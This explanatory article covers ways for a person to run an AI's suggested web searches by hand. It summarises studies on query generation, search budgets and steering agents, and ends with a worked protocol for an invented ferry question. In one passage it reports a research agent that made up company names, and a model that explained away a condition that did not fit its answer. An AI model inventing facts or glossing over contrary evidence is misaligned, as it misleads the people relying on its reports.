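At maximum effort, the model ran out of calls on three-quarters of the questions and scored less than half what it did at high effort. A person with time for only 20 searches should probably avoid the maximum setting.

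## Setting up suggested queries so that a person can run them

A person can run an AI's queries in four main ways, which differ mostly in how often the person gives results back to the AI. The table shows how each would work for the question about the librettist, which took nine searches, five of them in a dependent chain.

| Arrangement | Searches | Times the person returns results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
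| One list fixed in advance | 4 | 1 | The prize's founder, the organist, the year 1934 and six editors, but no librettist |
| The AI answers first, and the person runs only the checks | 6 | 1 | Confirmation, if the AI's answer was right |
| Batches, each revised after results come back | 9 | 5 | Nell Arden |
| One query at a time | 9 | 9 | Nell Arden |

### One list fixed in advance

The person asks the AI for every query it would run, runs them all, pastes back the results and asks for an answer. The queries can draw on the AI's knowledge of terminology and likely sources, but they can't follow up on anything the searches reveal. On the librettist question, the list can't include a query for Ivo Kest's birthplace, because a search first has to reveal that Kest founded the prize. A fixed list can still work by luck, since a query for librettists who edited the *Corran Herald* might lead straight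 to Arden.

The best evidence on fixed queries comes from systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a narrow question, usually in medicine. Reviewers search databases with Boolean queries, which join terms with AND, OR and NOT. These queries often have dozens of clauses, according to *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026), a survey of specialist search. Researchers judge a query by its recall (the share of all relevant studies that it finds) and precision (the share of its results that are relevant).

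*Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?* (2023) found that ChatGPT's queries had higher precision but lower recall than those of earlier automatic methods. It recommended ChatGPT's queries for rapid reviews, where time is short. The same prompt produced different queries each time, and their recall varied more than their precision.

Wang, Scells and colleagues (2025) later tried to reproduce both studies with ten models, in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*, and got much lower recall. The table shows results on about 70 medical reviews, using the prompt with the highest recall in each case.

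| Who wrote the query | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 84.4% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT, original 2023 study | 50.4% | 7.5% |
| GPT-3.5, reproduction without validity checks | 15.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-3.5, with validity checks | 51.1% | 10.6% |
| OpenAI's o1, with validity checks | 65.5% | 10.8% |

At these rates, if a topic had 100 relevant studies, the experts' query would find 84 of them among about 4,000 results, and o1's query would find 65 among about 600. A reviewer who must not miss a study needs the longer list, but someone who wants a good selection by the end of the day may prefer the shorter one.

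Wang and colleagues blame much of the reproduction's low recall on malformed queries that retrieved nothing. Their own software checked the brackets and operators, then ran each query on the medical database PubMed. If the query returned no documents or more than a million, the model had to try again, up to 20 times. A person can also send a query back to the model to be fixed when it returns nothing or far too many documents.

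Low recall is harder to notice, because the results don't show which studies the query missed. The person can test for it by checking whether the query finds a few studies they already know are relevant. Known studies can also help the AI write the query. On a second collection, GPT-3.5 reached 64.4% recall when it worked step by step from a known study, compared with at most 30.5% under the other prompts. Precision fell to 0.8%, so the person would have far more to read.

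*Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) divides query writing into stages. The model breaks down the review's aim, identifies the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome, adds synonyms for each, and combines everything into a query. The synonym stage is probably important, because in the 2023 study, asking ChatGPT to list the patients, treatment and so on before writing the query raised precision but lowered recall.

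Medical research also offers some support for leaving the searching to people. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that language models can write search syntax but can't yet run searches or screen results reliably enough for systematic reviews. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, ChatGPT-5 found only 25 of the 59 clinical studies that human reviewers had included in cardiology reviews. It missed 34, including seven key references, but it also found another 34 that the reviewers had not included, and seven of those were key references too.

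The benefit of suggestions may also depend on who uses them. *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies* compared librarians' usual searches with ones they built using PubReMiner, a tool that counts the words in relevant papers. The tool helped in only some reviews, and results varied between librarians.

### Running only the checks

In this arrangement, the AI proposes an answer from memory, lists the conditions in the question and suggests one or two queries to test each. For the librettist, it would have to name Arden, the composer and the opera. The person then has all the names from the start, so they can run the six checks in one batch. This helps because checking an answer usually takes fewer searches than finding it.

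The arrangement is useful only if the AI's memory is good enough. In tests by Liu, Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 6.3% of BrowseComp from memory, and 12.6% when it could make up to 100 searches and open 100 pages. On the Chinese version, it scored 27.8% from memory and 31.5% with the tools. A person who searched only to check the AI's answers could therefore have answered most of the Chinese questions that the ordinary agent could.

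A common sign of a wrong answer is that the searches return plenty about the proposed person or place but nothing about the condition being checked. Another is that the AI explains a condition away, as GLM 5.1 did when it settled on Uttarakhand in the question about the state bird. The person can then ask for one more candidate, and switch to batches if that fails too.

### Working in batches

The person asks for two to four queries at a time and returns the results together. The AI then revises its plan before writing the next batch. This keeps most of an agent's ability to react to results. GPT-5 was about as accurate with three calls per turn as with one, and needed roughly half as many turns.

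The main sign of trouble is that batches stop producing evidence, but a single empty batch means little. In Liu and Zhu's tests on BrowseComp-Plus, at least 77.5% of each agent's searches added no new supporting document. If every search had an 80% chance of adding nothing, a batch of three would come back empty about half the time (0.8³), and three batches in a row would come back empty about 13% of the time (0.8⁹). It therefore makes sense to try another approach after one empty batch and to consider stopping after three in a row.

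Near-repeat queries are easier to catch, because the person can see them before running anything. If a query only rearranges the words of one that failed, the person can cross it out and ask for a query based on a different clue.

Fixation on a misread clue is harder to spot. The same name keeps appearing in the queries, and the AI treats each conflicting result as an exception or as a mistake in the question. Asking the AI to think again may not help, because the misreading is still in the chat. The person can instead open a new chat, paste in only the clue and ask what it could mean.

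### One query at a time

This arrangement keeps everything an agent gains from reacting to results, because each query can draw on all the earlier ones. *Boolean queries are all you need?* (Clarke and Smucker, 2026) describes a program called Vole that does little more than pass messages between GPT-5.5 and a search engine, so a person could take its place.

At each step, the model can do one of three things:

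1. Send a new query and receive a 200-word extract from the top document.
2. Ask for the next document from an earlier query.
3. Ask for a whole document.

The model rates each new document for relevance from 0 to 3. If a query returns a document the model has already rated, the program skips it and notifies the model. The run ends after 50 rated documents or 100 model calls.

Vole's task was to find relevant documents for 86 topics, not to answer questions. It scored 0.686 out of 1 on a measure of ranking quality, which was better than many ordinary search systems but below a system that used a language model to reorder its results (0.820). Clarke and Smucker used a language model to assess documents that nobody had rated before. Without those assessments, Vole would have scored 0.534.

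Vole averaged just under 74 model calls per topic. If each call took a person 10 seconds to copy the result and 33 seconds of waiting, a topic would take about 53 minutes. The extracts are short, though, and a search in the BrowseComp-Plus experiments returned about ten times as much text.

The person is likely to lose patience before the AI runs out of queries to suggest. By the fiftieth query, they may skip one or paste the wrong extract, and the AI would have no way to detect the mistake. Numbering the queries and results makes such mistakes easier to find.

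### Trials in which people steer an agent

No trial appears to have directly compared people running an AI's web queries with an agent answering the same questions alone. The closest trials let people redirect an agent that still runs its own searches.

For *Interaction as Intelligence*, Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) built Deep Cognition, a research agent that users can pause and correct at any point. They tested it on 22 questions from the Chinese version of BrowseComp, with four people in each user group.

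| Who steered the agent | Correct answers out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 |
| People with middle-school-level knowledge | 10 |
| People with graduate-level education | 16 |

These results tentatively suggest that what a person knows matters more than having a person involved, though they come from few questions and people. Someone who only copies and pastes has even less influence than the people who answered 10 correctly, so the gain to 16 is a poor guide to how well such a person would do.

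In a separate test, 13 graduate students used the agent on questions of their own and rated the reports. The reports averaged 4.1 out of 5 when the students steered the agent and 2.5 when they didn't. But the students gave an average of 4.3 to reports that Google's Gemini Deep Research wrote without steering. Using a better agent may therefore improve a report more than a person's help does.

The students usually stepped in to clarify the question or add something they knew, and left the browsing and summarising to the AI. People who run the suggested queries themselves would be doing work that these students preferred to hand over.

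In *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 15 frequent users of research agents try a system they could interrupt. The users rated its support for steering at 4.4 out of 5. The researchers tested the system's accuracy without users, so those tests don't show whether steering improved the answers.

An attentive person can redirect an agent's search and catch its errors, as an example from Pan and colleagues shows. A recruiter asks an agent for the Chinese founders in a group of new companies, and it starts collecting names from scattered web pages. The recruiter tells it to find a complete list of the companies first. Later, she notices repeated "page not found" errors and discovers that the agent has made up some company names. Someone running the searches by hand would see the same errors.

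*Carnot* (Russo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows the user a plan and waits for corrections before it runs anything. In the paper's example, an analyst wants to find complaints about a company's products. After running the first few steps, the analyst sees that a filter uses only the star ratings, not the written reviews. The analyst corrects that step, and the system continues without repeating the earlier ones.

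Thakur, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SteerSearch*, found that when a user redirects a search agent midway, the agent may gather the evidence for the new question and then answer the old one. They call this answer-target anchoring. For example, a user asks which team Louis Dunbar played for, then interrupts to ask how many countries the team has played in. The agent looks up the countries but replies "the Harlem Globetrotters".

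To measure the effect of interruptions, one study split questions from four benchmarks into a series of interruptions. A small model trained on uninterrupted searches averaged about 34% on the original questions but only 11.1% on the interrupted versions. Training with interruptions raised its average on the interrupted versions to 31.3%. A slightly larger and newer model fell only from about 41% to 36.6%, so the problem may be milder still in leading models. Anyone who changes the question partway can guard against this problem by restating the new question in full each time they return results.

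A compromise is to let the AI search by itself but require a person's approval for any other action, such as sending a message or filling in a form.

### Making each search count

When every search takes a person some effort, the AI should choose its searches carefully. In *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, McCleary and Ghawaly (2026) allowed six models one, two, three or unlimited searches on three sets of factual questions. The table gives the average accuracy of the six models.

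| Question set | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59.2% | 67.5% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| HotpotQA | 56.1% | 71.3% | 75.0% | 74.9% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.4% | 24.9% | 28.5% | 34.4% |

McCleary and Ghawaly conclude that the gains level off after about three searches. Average accuracy supports this for HotpotQA, but on the other two sets it rose by another 4.5 and 5.9 points when searches were unlimited. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 71% to 86%. The models searched fixed collections known to contain the answers, so three searches is a sensible starting limit for a short factual question but not for a BrowseComp question.

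On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by an average of 5.7 points when the models wrote a plan before searching. A better search engine added 9.3 points. The plan is especially worthwhile for a person, who only has to ask for it.

Telling the AI how many searches remain also helps, as a running count did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Liu, Wang and colleagues then built the count into a fuller method called BATS, which also relies on written instructions instead of training.

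BATS first sorts the clues in a question into exploration clues, which produce candidates, and verification clues, which test them. The model keeps a checklist of its steps, including those that failed, so that it doesn't repeat them. When it has an answer, it marks each condition as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify. If all are satisfied, it accepts the answer. If some remain unverified but the lead is promising and enough calls are left, it continues. Otherwise it switches to another lead. Before continuing or switching, it replaces the accumulated text with a short summary that includes what went wrong.

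BATS also gained more from a higher cap on tool calls. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, counting only first answers, the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro agent scored 30.7% at every cap from 30 calls per tool upwards. With BATS, it beat that score at a cap of five and reached 37.4% at a cap of 200. On the English version, BATS scored 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check. The score fell to 17.0% without planning and to 15.4% without checking.

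A model can also learn to manage a budget through training. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, trained small models in two phases. At first, the model saw how many searches it had left on every turn, and its allowance gradually fell from five to one. Later, it saw only the total at the start and had to keep track for itself. Part of the reward for a correct answer depends on the share of the budget left over:

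share saved = (searches allowed − searches used) ÷ searches allowed

A correct answer that uses two of five searches leaves a 0.6 share of them unused. The model gets no reward for saving searches if its answer is wrong, and the reward counts for less on questions that it usually gets wrong, where it may need every search.

With up to five searches, the method averaged 43.1% across seven question sets, compared with 40.3% for the best alternative using the same model. On one set, it scored about 38% with three searches and 42% with eight, although it had never trained with more than five.

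A reward for saving searches could teach a model to give up too soon. Sun and colleagues tested this by training a second version without the reward and comparing the two on about 12,500 questions. The version with the reward got 417 questions right that the other missed, and missed 77 that the other got right. It had searches left on only 41 of those 77. These questions need only a few searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so stopping early may be riskier on the open web.

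Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Seer*, go further and try out searches in imagination. Their system, also called Seer, adds two trained models to an agent. One is a simulator, which learned from about 700,000 recorded tool calls to predict what a search or page would return. The other is an estimator, which learned from complete research runs how promising a partly finished search is. Each turn then has four steps:

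1. The agent proposes several possible actions, such as different queries.
2. The simulator writes a likely result for each.
3. The estimator scores the research so far with each imagined result added.
4. The software runs only the action that comes out best, and gives the agent the real result.

The software discards the imagined results, so they can't become false evidence. The table shows accuracy on GAIA's general assistant tasks and on 200 BrowseComp questions.

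| Agent | Benchmark | Without Seer | 4 candidates per turn | 32 candidates per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | GAIA | 13.6% | 29.1% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GAIA | 22.3% | 35.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | GAIA | 68.9% | 76.7% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | BrowseComp | 1.0% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | BrowseComp | 2.5% | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | BrowseComp | 34.5% | 37.0% | 42.5% |

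On BrowseComp, the agent made about as many real tool calls with Seer as without it. A person running the searches would therefore get better answers for about the same amount of work, while a computer did the extra work of comparing candidates.

More candidates don't always help. Using 32 candidates did worse than using the best smaller number in 14 of 40 comparisons, probably because a longer list gives the estimator more chances to overrate a poor option. Zhou and colleagues also compared the estimator's choices with those of GPT-5.5, which was given the correct answer. For the largest agent on GAIA, the two chose the same candidate out of four 25% of the time, about as often as if the estimator had picked at random.

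The method is also hard to copy in an ordinary chat. When small models imagined and rated the results themselves, without the trained simulator and estimator, average accuracy was no better than with no imagined searches (8.0% against 8.3%, and 13.9% against 14.2%). A leading model might do better, but these tests don't show that.

Having the person run a batch of three or four queries is a practical substitute for simulating the results, because the AI then reads real ones. In a version of Seer that ran all four candidate queries before choosing, the smallest agent scored 38.8% on GAIA, compared with 29.1% using the simulator. Six of the eight agents tested did better with real results. The drawback is that the person has to run more searches.

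### A worked protocol

Suppose someone asks this invented question: "A ferry sank off Varnholm in the 1950s. It had earlier carried passengers on a lake under another name, and its last captain wrote a memoir. What was the earlier name?" They are willing to run 18 searches in batches of three, saving the last batch for checks.

1. The person opens a chat with web access turned off, and gives the AI the question, the total number of searches and the batch size.
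2. The AI lists the conditions, says which ones could produce candidates and writes a short plan. The person corrects any misreading before running a search.
3. In each turn, the AI states what it has found and where, which leads it has rejected and how many searches remain. It then suggests three queries that differ in more than their wording.
4. The person crosses out near-repeats and anything private, and runs the rest. For each query, they paste back the title, address and short description of the top five results. If a page looks useful, they open it and add about 200 words around the relevant passage. For a page that has already come up, they write only "seen in search 4", or whichever search it was.

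New evidence means a fact that supports a candidate or rules one out. The person decides what to do after each batch as follows.

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every condition has a source | Accept the answer and stop |
| One batch brings no new evidence | Ask for queries that start from a different clue |
| Two in a row bring none | Open a new chat with the question, the confirmed facts and the rejected leads, but not the favoured answer |
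| Three in a row bring none, or the searches run out | Ask for the best answer and a list of what remains unconfirmed, then stop |

The search might go like this.

| Batch | Queries | Results | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Varnholm ferry sunk 1950s"; "Varnholm shipwrecks list"; "ferry captain memoir Varnholm" | Two ferries, *Halla* (1952) and *Brenna* (1957) | Look into both |
| 2 | "Halla ferry Varnholm built"; "Brenna ferry Varnholm built"; "Brenna 1957 sinking captain" | *Halla* was new in 1948 and served only Varnholm; *Brenna*'s captain was Olav Sten | Reject *Halla* |
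| 3 | "Brenna ferry former name"; "Brenna ferry Varnholm renamed"; "Brenna ship history" | The same pages as in batch 2 | Start from the lake instead |
| 4 | "lake steamers sold to Varnholm"; "Varnholm ferry company fleet list"; "Olav Sten memoir" | A fleet list says the company bought *Brenna* in 1949 as the lake steamer *Svana*; a library lists Sten's memoir | Check *Svana* |
| 5 | "Svana lake steamer passengers"; "Svana sold 1949 renamed Brenna"; "Olav Sten last captain Brenna" | A museum page confirms the passenger service, sale and new name; a newspaper confirms the captain | Accept *Svana* |

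The second query in batch 3 nearly repeats the first, so the person could have crossed it out. The fleet list turned up only when the AI stopped putting *Brenna* in every query.

At one minute per search and two minutes of waiting per batch, these 15 searches take 25 minutes, plus the time spent opening pages. All 18 would have taken 30 minutes, so the person knows before starting how long the searches could take at most.
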